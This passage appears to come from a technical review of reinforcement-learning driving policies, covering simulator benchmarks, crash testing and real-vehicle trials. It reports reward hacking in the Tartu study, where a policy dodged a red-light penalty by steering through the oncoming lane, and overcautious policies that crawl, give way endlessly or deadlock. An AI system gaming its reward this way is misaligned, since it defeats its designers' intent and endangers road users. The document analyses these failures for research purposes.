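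Gigaflow detects collisions but doesn't simulate injuries or deaths, so the result is not a fatality rate. The average US rate is about one death per 146 million km, which is 49 times the distance between Gigaflow's incidents. The policy would match that rate if one incident in 49 killed somebody. It would be much safer if the incidents were mostly scraped bumpers, and much more dangerous if many were head-on crashes. The published average distance between incidents doesn't distinguish between these cases.

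At such low incident rates, simulator errors also matter. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues write that very rare bugs caused most of the recorded collisions and road departures until the researchers fixed them. Most of the remaining departures came from gaps between lanes in the map files, some less than a millimetre wide.

### The same policy in unfamiliar traffic

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues also tested the policy on three outside benchmarks without further training, and it beat the best earlier result on each. On nuPlan it scored 93.8 out of 100, compared with 92.2. In Waymax, it collided in 0.43 per cent of scenes, compared with 4.59 per cent for a policy trained to imitate human drivers. Replays of the real human drivers had collisions in 0.61 per cent of scenes, so most of the policy's remaining collisions are probably poor evidence of how well it drives.

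The researchers reached the same conclusion when they reviewed the collisions themselves. They attributed all 15 collisions on nuPlan to the benchmark, including four in which a replayed pedestrian walked into a car that was standing still or trying to get out of the way. In Waymax, they reviewed 187 collisions in 44,097 scenes and judged five to be avoidable and the policy's fault.

Those scenes last eight seconds each, or 98 hours in total, so the policy caused an avoidable collision about once every 20 hours. When driving among copies of itself, it went about 153,000 hours (17.5 years) between incidents of any kind. The comparison is rough, because the Waymax scenes come from real traffic with imperfect sensor data and five collisions are a very small sample. But the rates differ by a factor of several thousand, which is too much to ignore when the 17.5-year figure is used to describe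 how safely the policy drives.

### The attempt to repeat it in Tartu

Sisask and colleagues followed Gigaflow's approach when they trained their Tartu policies in PufferDrive. They used a Transformer, the type of network behind most language models, and a simpler network closer to Gigaflow's. Both were about a tenth the size of Gigaflow's. The table shows how the Transformer compares.

| Test | Gigaflow | Tartu Transformer |
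|---|---|---|
| CARLA Leaderboard 1.0 test routes, driving score | 93 | 29 |
| CARLA LAV routes, driving score | 99 | 17 |
| CARLA Longest6 routes, driving score | 92 | 23 |
| Waymax, scenes with a collision | 0.43% | 2.20% |
| Waymax, scenes where the car left the road or hit its edge | 0.43% | about 1.5% |

The last Tartu figure is calculated from the overall Waymax score. The Transformer's driving scores in CARLA were low mainly because it ran red lights and stop signs and left the route. Its collision rates with vehicles and pedestrians were broadly similar to Gigaflow's. Gigaflow also had an advantage in CARLA because its training maps were variants of CARLA's maps.

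Sisask and colleagues trained their Transformer on 57 years of driving experience, compared with Gigaflow's 9,500. But the amount of experience isn't the whole explanation, because their simpler network trained on 630 years and collided in 4.32 per cent of the Waymax scenes, about twice as often as the Transformer.

Some of the red-light violations were *reward hacking*, which means earning a high score in a way the designers didn't intend. The simulator represents a red light as a line across the lane that enters the junction, and a car loses points for crossing that line. The policy learned to avoid the penalty by steering around the line through the oncoming lane, which on a real street would put the car in the path of oncoming traffic. About 16 per cent of the 110 violations that Sisask and colleagues inspected were of this kind. Most of the other violations arose because CARLA and the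 training simulator define running a red light differently.

Gigaflow had very few red-light violations, although Sisask and colleagues believe its reward for traffic lights was very similar. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues had limited red lights in training to 10 seconds to avoid a related problem. A discounted reward loses value while the car waits, so running a long red light can become worthwhile.

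The Tartu policy's behaviour at junctions shows how copies of a policy can drive safely together by a rule of their own. Sisask and colleagues set up 63 encounters in which a car on a main road and a car on a side road with a give-way line would have collided at constant speed. There were no collisions, but in 59 per cent of encounters the car on the main road gave way. Hiding the lines from the policy changed its behaviour in only one encounter. A human driver on the main road would usually expect the car on the side road to wait, so the same habit could cause a crash in real traffic.

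The policy also often failed to stop for pedestrians. When someone was waiting at a crosswalk, the car stopped in 39 per cent of 64 test scenes. When the pedestrian was already crossing, it stopped in 14 per cent, passed behind them in 71 per cent and drove in front of them in 15 per cent. Passing behind works well in this simulator, where pedestrians follow a fixed path, but a real person may hesitate or turn back.

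### A policy's own kind and other traffic

Distelzweig and colleagues tested whether self-play policies depend on driving with familiar partners. In the 1,000 busy scenes of their benchmark, BehaviorBench, a policy trained with a simple reward for arriving, avoiding collisions and staying on the road caused almost no collisions when driving among copies of itself. Its at-fault collision rate was about ten times as high among cars controlled by the Intelligent Driver Model, and higher still among replayed human drivers.

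More training didn't close the gap. Distelzweig and colleagues tested the policy at intervals during training, up to 100 billion steps, and its collision rate among the rule-based cars did not fall steadily. A more detailed reward, with terms for comfort and lane position, widened the gap.

These were not Gigaflow's policies, and Distelzweig and colleagues credit Gigaflow's reward conditioning with narrowing the gap. They add that it needs an enormous amount of training and that designers still have to choose the range of reward weights, which can have unexpected effects. In traffic made up of rule-based cars, a policy set to drive cautiously crashed slightly more often than one with normal settings, apparently because hesitating in dense traffic can cause collisions.

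Their remedy is to leave routine driving to a rule-based planner and use the learned policy only when none of the planner's 15 options works. On nuPlan, the learned policy alone scored 91 out of 100 for avoiding at-fault collisions, while the rule-based planner scored 98 both alone and in combination with the learned policy. The learned policy therefore mainly helps the car get through busy scenes where the planner would be stuck.

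### Half an hour of human driving

Cornelisse and colleagues changed the policy instead of the traffic. They first trained a small network to imitate a few minutes or hours of recorded human driving. Then they trained a second network by self-play, with 1 point for arriving and −1 for a collision or for leaving the road, and an extra penalty for driving differently from the imitator:

$$\text{penalty} = \lambda\, D_{\text{KL}}(\tau \,\|\, \pi)$$

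Here τ stands for the probabilities the imitator assigns to each action in a given scene, and π for the learner's. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far apart they are, and λ is 0.075. If the imitator has a 90 per cent probability of braking, a learner with an 80 per cent probability incurs a penalty of about 0.003, and one with a 10 per cent probability incurs about 0.13. The learner can therefore depart from the human example only where doing so brings enough reward.

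The table gives the results in 10,000 Waymo scenes held out of training. The last row is for a policy trained by imitation and then fine-tuned in simulation, without self-play.

| Human driving data | Collisions among copies | At-fault collisions, replayed humans | All collisions, replayed humans | Left the road, replayed humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0% | 2.1% | 2.7% | 0.6% |
| 10 minutes | 1.0% | 1.4% | 3.9% | 1.4% |
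| 30 minutes | 0.2% | 0.7% | 2.0% | 1.4% |
| 3 hours | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.6% | 1.2% |
| 30 hours | 0.0% | 0.8% | 1.4% | 1.1% |
| 52 days, without self-play | 6.1% | 1.6% | 4.4% | 1.1% |

Adding half an hour of human driving data cut at-fault collisions by two thirds, and more data helped little. But the cars left the road about twice as often as without human data, so the combined rate of at-fault collisions and road departures fell less, from 2.7 to 2.1 per cent. With ten minutes of data, the total number of collisions rose. The policy was at fault in fewer of them, so the increase probably came from replayed cars running into a car that drove more slowly than the one in the recording.

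Without human data, the policy drove very fast, finishing its episodes in 38 steps on average, compared with 64 for the policies with human data. It did so because later rewards were discounted. At the discount factor of 0.99, arriving after 38 steps is worth 0.68 points and arriving after 64 steps is worth 0.53. Assuming any crash would happen halfway through the trip, the fast trip scores better on average than a crash-free slow one as long as its crash probability is below about 10 per cent.

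Slower driving also made the collisions less violent. Cornelisse and colleagues calculated the delta-v of each at-fault collision:

| | Without human data | With human data |
|---|---|---|
| At-fault collisions | 213 | 62 |
| Average delta-v | 2.10 m/s | 1.78 m/s |
| Highest delta-v | 14.80 m/s | 7.36 m/s |
| Share above 15 mph (24 km/h) | 23.3% | 2.0% |

The average fell by only 15 per cent, but the most dangerous collisions nearly disappeared. If the shares in the last row hold for all the at-fault collisions, about 50 were violent without human data and one was with it. On the fourth-power curve for people in cars, the worst collision had a 4.7 per cent chance of being fatal without human data and a 0.3 per cent chance with it. That curve doesn't apply to pedestrians, and the table doesn't show how many of the collisions involved them.

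Cornelisse and colleagues also tested the 200 most difficult scenes they could find, where the at-fault collision rate rose from 0.7 per cent to between 2.1 and 2.8 per cent. They note that some of these collisions were almost unavoidable because replayed cars cut in abruptly. They say it is still an open question how well results with replayed or rule-based drivers carry over to real roads.

### Gentler impacts with camera images

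The policies described so far receive the positions of other road users directly. In *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving*, Rowe, Girgis and colleagues (2026) trained one that works from camera images. Self-play with images would have taken too long, so they first trained a "teacher" on exact positions, using Gigaflow's reinforcement learning method. A larger "student" network then drove all the cars in a simulator that draws vehicles and people as plain boxes, and learned to plan the paths the teacher would have chosen. Finally, they adapted the student's image-processing component to real camera images.

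In HUGSIM, a simulator that reconstructs real streets from photographs, the self-play student collided at an average of 1.95 metres per second (7 km/h). A network of the same design that had learned by imitating human drivers collided at an average of 5.27 metres per second (19 km/h), a speed at which an impact has about seven times as much energy. For a pedestrian, the injury curve that Ramesh and colleagues use gives a 7 per cent risk of serious injury at the lower speed and 16 per cent at the higher one.

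These averages don't show how often either policy crashed or how bad its worst crash was. The overall driving scores were close, at 38.5 and 35.7 out of 100, and both policies completed only about half of their routes. In the hardest scenes, where other cars try to cause a collision, the imitator scored higher, 32.5 to 21.6. Rowe and colleagues found that it tended to drive fast and so escaped some attackers, while the self-play student gave way and often got stuck. A benchmark that rewards progress can therefore favour the policy that has more dangerous collisions.

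Self-play accounts for only part of the improvement. In a comparison with a simpler version of the network, pure imitation of the teacher scored 18.6. Letting one car learn from the situations it got itself into raised the score to 30.1, and letting all the cars do so raised it to 33.2. The student learned only from scenes made of boxes, with no debris, bad weather or difficult light.

### What more training can fix

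Training at large scale teaches a policy to handle difficult encounters with other cars. In one of Gigaflow's tests, an obstruction forces several lanes of traffic into one. After 100 million steps of training, the cars left their lanes and crashed. After 10 billion they sometimes merged, and after 100 billion all of them got through reliably. Nobody had programmed this manoeuvre or shown the policy a human example. Lack of practice, one of the main obstacles to learning from rare crashes, is therefore much less of a problem for conflicts that the simulator can produce.

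How well these results carry over depends on which other drivers were in the simulation. Cornelisse and colleagues also trained some policies only against replayed human drivers. These policies had an at-fault collision rate of 0.2 to 0.3 per cent in replayed traffic, lower than any self-play policy in the table, but 0.8 to 1.2 per cent among copies of themselves. Each kind of policy did best in the kind of traffic it was trained in, so a low collision rate in one kind is weak evidence of a low rate in another. Reward conditioning and human data both help by preparing the policy for more varied or more realistic behaviour from other drivers, but neither study tested its policy with people who could react to it.

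The evidence is weakest for people on foot. *SHRED* (2026) notes that all of Gigaflow's road users move according to the same vehicle model, so its pedestrians steer like very small cars and can't step sideways. In the Tartu study, pedestrians followed fixed paths, and Rowe and colleagues replayed recorded pedestrian movements. *SHRED* instead trains pedestrians and cyclists alongside the cars, with their own ways of moving, rewards and destinations. These pedestrians and cyclists can react to a car, but they learn from rewards that researchers chose, not from how real people behave in front of a car.

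## Tests on rebuilt and generated crashes

Gigaflow's policy rarely crashed when it drove among copies of itself, so ordinary simulated driving seldom shows what such a policy does just before an impact. Testers can save time by starting each test close to a crash. Some rebuild real crashes, and others train a program to create new ones.

### Fatal crashes rebuilt in simulation

Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2021), in *Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes*, tested Waymo's driving software in simulations of fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, where the company runs a driverless taxi service. The city had 107 fatal crashes between 2008 and 2017. The researchers excluded crashes with missing records, unsuitable vehicles, unmapped roads or speed limits above 45 mph (72 km/h), leaving 72. An outside engineering firm worked out the paths and speeds from police reports,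 photographs and other records, without knowing that Waymo would use the results.

In each simulation, the software replaced either the *initiator*, the human driver whose unexpected move led to the crash, or the *responder*, the human driver who had to react to that move.

| Role | Simulations | Collision avoided | Less severe | Unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initiator | 52 | 52 | 0 | 0 |
| Responder | 39 | 32 | 4 | 3 |

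When Scanlon and colleagues replaced the original driver with Waymo's software, they shifted the timing so that the two vehicles would still collide if neither reacted. Otherwise the test would have been too easy, because software that keeps to the speed limit could miss a speeding driver's crash just by reaching the junction later. They started the software's vehicle far enough back that its sensors couldn't yet detect the other party, who followed a fixed path without braking or swerving. This is a harsh assumption, because real drivers often brake. The researchers ran each case five times and kept the worst result.

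As the initiator, the software avoided every crash without an emergency manoeuvre. It stopped at red lights, stayed in its lane and waited for a gap before turning left. As the responder, it avoided all ten crashes with pedestrians, nine of whom had crossed without right of way. Of the 32 crashes it avoided in this role, 20 required neither sharp steering nor braking harder than half the acceleration of gravity. In the three unchanged cases, another vehicle hit its car from behind, once while it was waiting at a red light.

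In the four less severe collisions, someone turned left across the path of the software-driven car. The table gives the responder's impact speed and the highest risk of serious injury to anyone involved.

| Who turned left | Impact speed: human driver | Impact speed: Waymo | Injury risk: human driver | Injury risk: Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motorcyclist | 69 km/h | 56 km/h | 48% | 37% |
| Car driver | 82 km/h | 47 km/h | 29% | 12% |
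| Car driver | 63 km/h | 21 km/h | 11% | 0.7% |
| Car driver | 68 km/h | 39 km/h | 29% | 13% |

The motorcyclist might well have died in either version. All four original crashes killed somebody, even though the calculated risk of serious injury was 48 per cent or less. Fatal crashes include a disproportionate number of frail people and unlucky impacts, so the true risks after the swap may also be higher than those in the table.

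Every human responder in the set had failed to avoid a fatal crash, so the results don't mean that the software would prevent 82 per cent of the deaths that responding drivers now fail to prevent. If 1,000 drivers meet the same badly judged left turn and 999 brake in time, only the driver who failed appears in the data. Scanlon and colleagues suggest that future work compare the software with an attentive driver or a car with automatic emergency braking. The sample is also small. If the cases were independent, 32 successes out of 39 would be compatible with a true rate from 67 to 91 per cent.

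The simulations mostly left out other traffic that could have hidden a pedestrian or a turning car, and they assumed average sensor performance. More importantly, they included only crashes that humans caused. Software can fail in ways that no human driver does, and simulating human-caused crashes can't measure how often that happens.

This was also a company's study of its own product. Scanlon and colleagues describe the software as a system of perception, prediction and planning modules, not as a policy trained purely by reinforcement learning. The study therefore shows how to test a driving system on rebuilt crashes, but it isn't evidence that reinforcement learning produces a safe system.

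### An adversary rewarded for likely crashes

Rebuilt crashes test how a car handles dangers that testers already know about. *Adaptive stress testing*, first applied to aircraft collision-avoidance systems, uses reinforcement learning to search for new dangers. A program called the adversary controls the surroundings of the car under test and gets its highest return by causing a crash through behaviour as ordinary as possible.

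Koren, Alsaif and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles*, tried this at a simulated crosswalk. The adversary controlled how the pedestrians accelerated and what errors the car's sensors made. Its reward at each step was

$$R = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if the car hits a pedestrian} \\ -10{,}000 - 1{,}000\,d & \text{if time runs out without a collision} \\ -\log(1 + M) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

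where *d* is the final distance between the car and the nearest pedestrian, and *M* measures how far an action is from the average one, in standard deviations. A pedestrian who walks straight on at a steady pace costs the adversary nothing. A deviation of one standard deviation costs 0.7 points, and one of three costs 1.4.

The car used a version of the Intelligent Driver Model that ignored anyone not yet on the road. In one scene, the pedestrian started 4 metres from the centre of the car's lane, and the adversary found a crash with a penalty of only 1.7 points. The pedestrian simply walked into the road, and the car responded too late. Koren and colleagues concluded that the car should also monitor the pavement.

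In the other two scenes, the adversary made a pedestrian turn towards the car, which incurred penalties of 62 and 52 points. The researchers blamed the pedestrian for these collisions and learned nothing from them about how to improve the car. They propose counting only collisions that are the car's fault under formal rules such as Responsibility-Sensitive Safety. But that would also exclude crashes that another road user caused but the car could have made less severe.

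The reward is a rough substitute for probability. If deviations follow a normal distribution, as Koren and colleagues assume, nine steps each one standard deviation from the average are far more likely than a single step nine standard deviations away. Yet the adversary loses 6.2 points for the nine mild steps and only 2.3 for the extreme one. It can therefore score higher with one violent, implausible movement than with a series of believable ones.

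Finding a crash this way takes fairly little computation. Deep reinforcement learning took 800,000 to 1 million simulator steps per scene, while an older search method needed 490 million and 1.6 billion in the two harder scenes. But engineers had to train a new adversary for every starting position, a drawback that Koren and Kochenderfer (2019) set out to remove in *Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing*. Even a hundred crashes from such a test may also all come from the same flaw, because learned adversaries tend to exploit failures they have already found and leave much of the range of possible failures unexplored, according to Beard and Baheri (2022) in *Black-Box Safety Validation of Autonomous Systems*.

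### From staged crashes to a real crash rate

A stress test can show that a crash is possible, but not how often it would happen on the road. Testers can estimate that rate by staging crashes and using importance sampling to correct for how often they staged them, as engineers can in training. Feng, Yan and colleagues (2021), in *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment*, applied this method to simulated motorway driving.

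The researchers first simulated ordinary traffic using recordings of drivers in Michigan. Every second, each simulated driver picks one of 33 manoeuvres with the same probabilities as the recorded drivers in similar situations. The program then multiplies the natural probability of each manoeuvre by the chance that it would lead to a crash with the car under test, and adds up the results for each driver. If any nearby driver could cause a crash, the program picks the one with the highest total and makes that driver's dangerous manoeuvres more likely, while the others keep driving naturally.

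Suppose a driver in the next lane has a 1 in 10,000 chance of cutting in at a given moment, and the test raises this to about one in two. If the driver does cut in, the test run gets a weight of

$$w = \frac{\text{natural probability}}{\text{probability in the test}} = \frac{0.0001}{0.5} = 0.0002$$

If the driver stays in lane, the weight is 0.9999/0.5, or about 2. The two weights average to 1, so the weighting doesn't change the total probability. When the program intervenes several times in one run, it multiplies the weights. The estimated crash rate is the sum of the weights of the runs that end in a crash, divided by the total number of runs.

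One of the cars that Feng and colleagues tested had learned to drive by deep reinforcement learning. In the dangerous traffic, it crashed in 4.6 per cent of runs, each 400 metres long. Its rate in natural traffic was one crash per 1.54 million miles, or 2.48 million km. The calculation for 10,000 runs is therefore roughly as follows:

| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Crashes in 10,000 runs | 460 |
| Average weight of a crash | 0.0000035 |
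| Sum of the weights | 0.0016 |
| Crashes per run in natural traffic | 0.00000016 |
| Distance per crash in natural traffic | about 2.5 million km |

The 460 staged crashes count as 0.0016 natural crashes, the number expected in 4,000 km of ordinary driving.

Feng and colleagues needed 141 million runs in natural traffic to estimate the rate to within about 30 per cent, but only 23,200 in the dangerous traffic, a speed-up of about 6,000 times. For a rule-based car, the speed-up was about 500 times. The method works because the program rarely intervenes, changing about five of the 350 manoeuvres that nearby drivers made per mile. If it had changed all of them, each run's weight would have been a product of hundreds of ratios, and the estimate would have been far too erratic.

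These figures are for crashes of any severity. In principle, testers could estimate deaths per kilometre by multiplying each crash's weight by the probability that it kills somebody. They would need realistic impact speeds and an injury formula suited to each kind of road user. Feng and colleagues sort their crashes into five types, such as rear-end and sideswipe collisions, but don't sort them by severity.

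### Learning only from critical moments

Feng, Liu and others extended this method in a 2023 *Nature* paper. They used dense reinforcement learning, which learns only from dangerous moments, to train neural networks that control when a surrounding car does something dangerous.

Yang, Bai and colleagues (2024) describe a simpler version in *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles*. Each training run starts in a critical state, one from which a crash is possible. The program deletes the uncritical states from the run and joins up the remaining ones. If a 20-second run has 200 steps and only six are critical, the information that it ended in a crash has to pass back through six steps instead of 200. Skipping the uncritical states loses nothing because they already have the correct value, a crash probability of zero.

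The 2023 team tested real automated cars on an urban track and a motorway track in Michigan. The traffic around the cars was virtual, so a simulated driver could cut in or run a red light without endangering anyone. According to University of Michigan's *Simulated terrible drivers cut the time and cost of AV testing* (2023), the method reduces the necessary test distance by 99.99 per cent, so 10,000 miles can replace 100 million. The method speeds up measuring how often a car crashes. It doesn't make the car safer, although the researchers expect the same approach to speed up training.

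### Two ways to get the wrong answer

The weights are correct only if the natural probabilities are correct. Suppose the traffic model assumes that drivers cut in once in 10,000 opportunities, while real drivers do so three times in 10,000. If all the car's crashes follow a single cut-in, each crash should have three times the weight it gets. The learned car in Feng and colleagues' test would then crash every 830,000 km instead of every 2.48 million. The researchers estimate that human drivers on US motorways crash about every 770,000 km on average, so most of the car's apparent advantage would disappear.

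If each crash requires two such manoeuvres, the estimate is wrong by a factor of nine. The car would crash every 280,000 km, nearly three times as often as human drivers. More test runs would make the wrong estimate look more precise without revealing the mistake.

Feng and colleagues' recordings included only about 14,000 lane changes. A manoeuvre that occurs once in 100,000 lane changes would probably be missing from them, and the test can't make a manoeuvre more common if its estimated natural probability is zero. They also used only daytime driving on dry roads and limited the simulated drivers' braking to 4 metres per second squared, so the car under test never met a driver ahead who braked at 8, as in an emergency stop. The test included no pedestrians or perception failures.

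A poor model of the car under test causes a different error. The program can't inspect the car's software, so it uses a stand-in, called a *surrogate model*, to predict which manoeuvres are dangerous for the car. Yang, Bai and colleagues tested a car with a surrogate that drove more cautiously than the car. The estimate didn't reach the true crash rate because the program didn't stage situations that the surrogate could handle but the car couldn't.

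Suppose 40 per cent of a car's crashes happen in such situations, and the car otherwise resembles the learned car above. Those crashes still occur at their natural rate, about once in 15 million runs. A test with 23,200 runs would almost certainly miss them, so its estimated crash rate would be 40 per cent too low. In theory, enough runs would correct this error, but not one caused by a wrong traffic model.

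To fix this, the researchers combined three surrogates, one normal, one aggressive and one cautious. With equal shares of each, the estimates matched the true rates for all three cars tested, at 27 to 36 times the speed of natural testing. Adjusting the shares to suit each car raised this to 43 to 46 times. The scenes involved only three vehicles, and the surrogates still have to cover every kind of situation in which the car could crash.

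### Making generated danger believable

Much recent work tries to generate crashes for training as well as testing. A model trained to imitate recorded traffic mostly learns uneventful driving. Rewarding simulated drivers for hitting the self-driving car produces many dangerous scenes, but real drivers aren't usually trying to hit anyone, as *Conditional Flow-VAE for Safety-Critical Traffic Scenario Generation* (2026) points out. *Proposal-Conditioned Latent Diffusion for Closed-Loop Traffic Scenario Generation* (2026) also describes the opposite problem, that strict realism requirements can make the attacks less effective. Its generator learns from recorded traffic and then edits a scene to make it more dangerous, while trying to keep the movements realistic.

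*Safety-Critical Scenarios Emerge from Initial Scenes* (2026) instead creates danger through how a scene starts, without making any driver behave aggressively afterwards. For example, a car may start too close to the one ahead. *Collision Snapshot Guided Time-Reversed Safety-Critical Scenario Generation* (2026) describes a third generator, COSTER, which builds a scene backwards in time, guided by a snapshot of a collision. Even if the final second is believable, the lead-up may not be, because the drivers still need a plausible reason to have ended up there.

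Designers can also control how hard an attack is. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Quantitative Representation of Scenario Difficulty for Autonomous Driving*, trained a simulated driver to cut in front of the car and saved copies of its network at different stages of training. Early copies attack clumsily, while later ones are more dangerous. Another network learned from all the copies to produce attacks of any chosen difficulty between mild and severe. The attacking driver always follows a smooth planned path, so it can't move in physically absurd ways, though it may still try manoeuvres that a real driver would have no reason to attempt.

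### What training on generated crashes teaches

*From Attacks to Curricula* showed that training on generated dangerous scenarios can reduce collisions. But a lower collision rate doesn't show that severe crashes became rarer, and a policy that succeeds against generated attacks may not drive more safely in ordinary traffic.

In the COSTER experiment, researchers trained policies on 1,000 scenes from each of several generators, including COSTER, and a control policy on 1,000 unmodified Waymo scenes. They tested the policies on hard recorded scenes and on 200 ordinary ones, and report that COSTER's scenes were more effective for training than the other generators' scenes. The ordinary scenes can reveal a policy that has become too timid to finish its journeys, but 200 are too few to measure severe crashes. A policy with no collisions in them could still have a true collision rate of 1.5 per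 cent. A better test would be to train a policy on generated crashes, then use importance sampling to estimate its rate of severe crashes under a different traffic model from the one used in training.

A car trained against implausible attacks can learn to be overcautious. Suppose it earns 1 point for a safe, prompt arrival and loses 1 for a crash. A car that crawls never crashes, but arrives so late that it earns only 0.6. If attacks cause a car at normal speed to crash in a share *a* of episodes, normal driving earns 1 − 2*a* on average, so crawling is the better policy when *a* exceeds 20 per cent. In real traffic, the share might be one in a million, and normal driving would earn far more than crawling.

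Attacks that no driver could survive are worse, because there is no good response to learn. *From Attacks to Curricula* cites evidence that training on such scenes severely reduces both efficiency and the share of journeys completed in normal traffic. Designers can filter out unsurvivable attacks, mix in ordinary driving, or weight the generated episodes to match their real frequency. Weighting corrects the balance between speed and caution but brings back the noise that makes rare crashes hard to learn from.

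Overcaution can also arise without generated attacks. *CounterPlay* (Wei, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that a well-trained self-play policy failed mostly by running out of time, either because it kept giving way or because it was deadlocked with other cars. A control group trained on unmodified scenes therefore helps show whether generated attacks made a policy overcautious.

To fix these failures, Wei and colleagues returned to a moment before each one and let the same policy try again in a different style, from cautious to aggressive. They kept a retry only if the car arrived safely and no other vehicle crashed or left the road when it hadn't in the original run, or did so earlier than it had. They repeated each successful retry with new random choices to rule out luck, then trained the policy to imitate the ones that passed. With only 1 per cent more training experience, the retrained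 policy achieved the best scores on BehaviorBench in all eight kinds of traffic. Setting the original policy to a more aggressive style didn't balance arrival and safety as well.

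## Reinforcement learning in real vehicles

When a policy learns on a real car, someone has to stop it before each crash, whereas in simulation it can crash thousands of times before it learns to brake. In *Learning to Drive in a Day*, Kendall, Hawke and colleagues (2018) describe what they believe was the first use of deep reinforcement learning on a full-sized car.

### Fifteen minutes on a private road

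The car was a Renault Twizy, a two-seat electric vehicle weighing 500 kg, and the course was 250 metres of private road. The policy's only task was to follow the lane. It received the car's speed, its steering angle and the image from one camera, and it chose a new steering angle and a target speed. An episode ended when the safety driver took control or the speed passed 10 km/h. The driver then put the car back in the lane while the on-board computer updated the network.

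A car that drove straight ahead needed 11 interventions to cover the 250 metres. After 35 episodes and 37 minutes of training, the best policy using raw images needed one. With a second network compressing the images, the best policy needed none after 11 episodes of training, which took 15 minutes and covered 195.5 metres.

The safety driver could also delete an episode that ended for a reason other than bad driving, often because another driver wanted to use the road. Deleting these episodes removed encounters with other traffic from the training data.

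The reward was the car's forward speed, with no collision penalty, so after an intervention the policy lost only the reward it would have earned by driving on. With the discount factor of 0.9, all future driving at a constant speed is worth 1/(1 − 0.9), or ten time steps. If the policy acted ten times a second and the car was travelling at 10 km/h, the loss was equivalent to 2.8 metres of driving, whether the car was heading for a hedge or a person.

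### When a takeover becomes training data

Kendall and colleagues warn that this signal fades as the policy improves, because the driver intervenes less often. One response is to learn more from each takeover. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *From Learning to Mastery*, use no reward. When the human takes over, their program stores both the human's action and the action the policy chose. It trains the network to give the human's action a value of 1 and the policy's action a value of −1.

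When the driver does not take over, an action gets its value from what follows. At ten decisions a second and a discount factor of 0.99, an action that leads to a rejected one three seconds later has a value of about −0.74, ignoring a bonus for varied behaviour. The policy can therefore learn to avoid both the final mistake and the situation that made the driver intervene. The researchers tested this on an unmanned ground vehicle, not a road car.

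Supervisors take over when something alarms them, so takeovers are an imperfect measure of danger. Every takeover gets the same label of −1 regardless of severity, like a flat collision penalty. If the supervisor overlooks a cyclist, the danger gets no label. Supervisors also need time to react, so the correction may start well after the mistake.

*Improving While Deployed* (2026) describes retraining a driving model already in use with data from human takeovers. The training data include human corrections shifted in time by 0.5 to 2.5 seconds. The researchers tested the retrained model in 596 difficult simulated scenes, divided into cut-ins, meeting oncoming traffic, passing obstructions, junctions and unprotected left turns. No category is specifically about pedestrians.

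### The usual route to the road

Most of the learning now happens before the policy reaches a vehicle. The policy first imitates recorded human drivers, which gives it basic competence without a phase of random driving. It then learns from its own mistakes through reinforcement learning in simulation. After that, engineers freeze the network so that the policy they tested is the one that drives. They also pass its commands through a safety filter, or at least limit the car's speed.

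*RAD* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) follows the first two steps. Its simulator is a photorealistic reconstruction of real streets, so the policy can practise with camera images instead of exact positions.

*DriveZero* (2026), a report by a team at the Chinese carmaker Xiaomi, describes a driving system trained without imitating human driving. A "teacher" policy that receives exact positions starts from random weights and trains in up to 196,608 simulated worlds at once, for about 21 hours on 96 graphics processors. A camera-only "student" then learns to reproduce the teacher's paths from recorded images. The simulated scenes still come from recorded traffic, and the pedestrians in them repeat their recorded movements.

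### Why learning rarely continues in traffic

A reinforcement learner has to try actions with unknown results. Kendall and colleagues added random noise to the policy's commands during training, and had to choose noise that the safety driver could anticipate. On a public street, this noise would also endanger people who never agreed to take part. Gao and colleagues give high safety risk and operating costs as reasons against training in real traffic.

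Sisask and colleagues write that reinforcement learning also needs far more driving experience than anyone can safely collect on real roads. A fleet of 1,000 cars, each driving ten hours a day, would need 50 days to match the 57 years of driving in their smaller training run and about 23 years to match Gigaflow's 9,500. Even at the average US death rate, 9,500 years of driving would kill about 11 people, and a policy that starts at random is far worse than the average driver.

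Unlike using a frozen policy, learning in traffic would also undermine the evidence that the car is safe, because every update would restart the count of test kilometres. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues make this point about changes to planning software.

Some researchers let a vehicle learn behind a protective controller, away from traffic. In *Beyond Safe Execution* (2026), a ground vehicle started with 24 human demonstrations, half of them passing an obstacle on the left and half on the right. The researchers then blocked one side and let the policy practise there and on a figure-of-eight course, while the controller corrected any unsafe actions it proposed. They tracked how often the controller did so, which matters because a policy that relies on constant correction is dangerous whenever the controller fails. They froze the policy for the final test, on a corner with obstacles.

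### A simulator-trained policy in a full-size van

One of the best-documented recent trials took place in Madison, Wisconsin, on 23 December 2025. In *Sim2Real-AD*, Huang, Wan and colleagues (2026) ran policies from DriveVLM-RL and VLM-RL, the two methods whose impact speeds differed widely in CARLA, in a Ford E-Transit van without further training on real roads.

Software replaces CARLA's exact overhead map by labelling the road, vehicles and people in the image from a single front camera and projecting them onto the ground plane. The policy then outputs a curve and a speed, and the software calculates the steering angle from the van's wheelbase. For a curve with a radius of 20 metres, the van needs a steering angle of 10.4 degrees, while a car with a 2.9-metre wheelbase would need 8.3. A policy that directly issued the car's steering angles would turn the van too little.

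The researchers ran each policy 20 times in each of three situations, with a safety driver on board and a speed cap of 15 km/h.

| Situation | DriveVLM-RL: completed | VLM-RL: completed |
|---|---|---|
| Following another vehicle | 18 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| Passing a stationary obstacle | 16 of 20 | 5 of 20 |
| Stop sign, possibly with a pedestrian near the crosswalk | 15 of 20 | 2 of 20 |

At the stop sign, the safety driver had to intervene in four of DriveVLM-RL's 20 runs and 16 of VLM-RL's. Both policies used the same van and software, so the gap is good evidence that the training reward affected how they drove. With so few runs, though, DriveVLM-RL's result is compatible with a true intervention rate from 6 to 44 per cent, so it doesn't show that the policy was safe.

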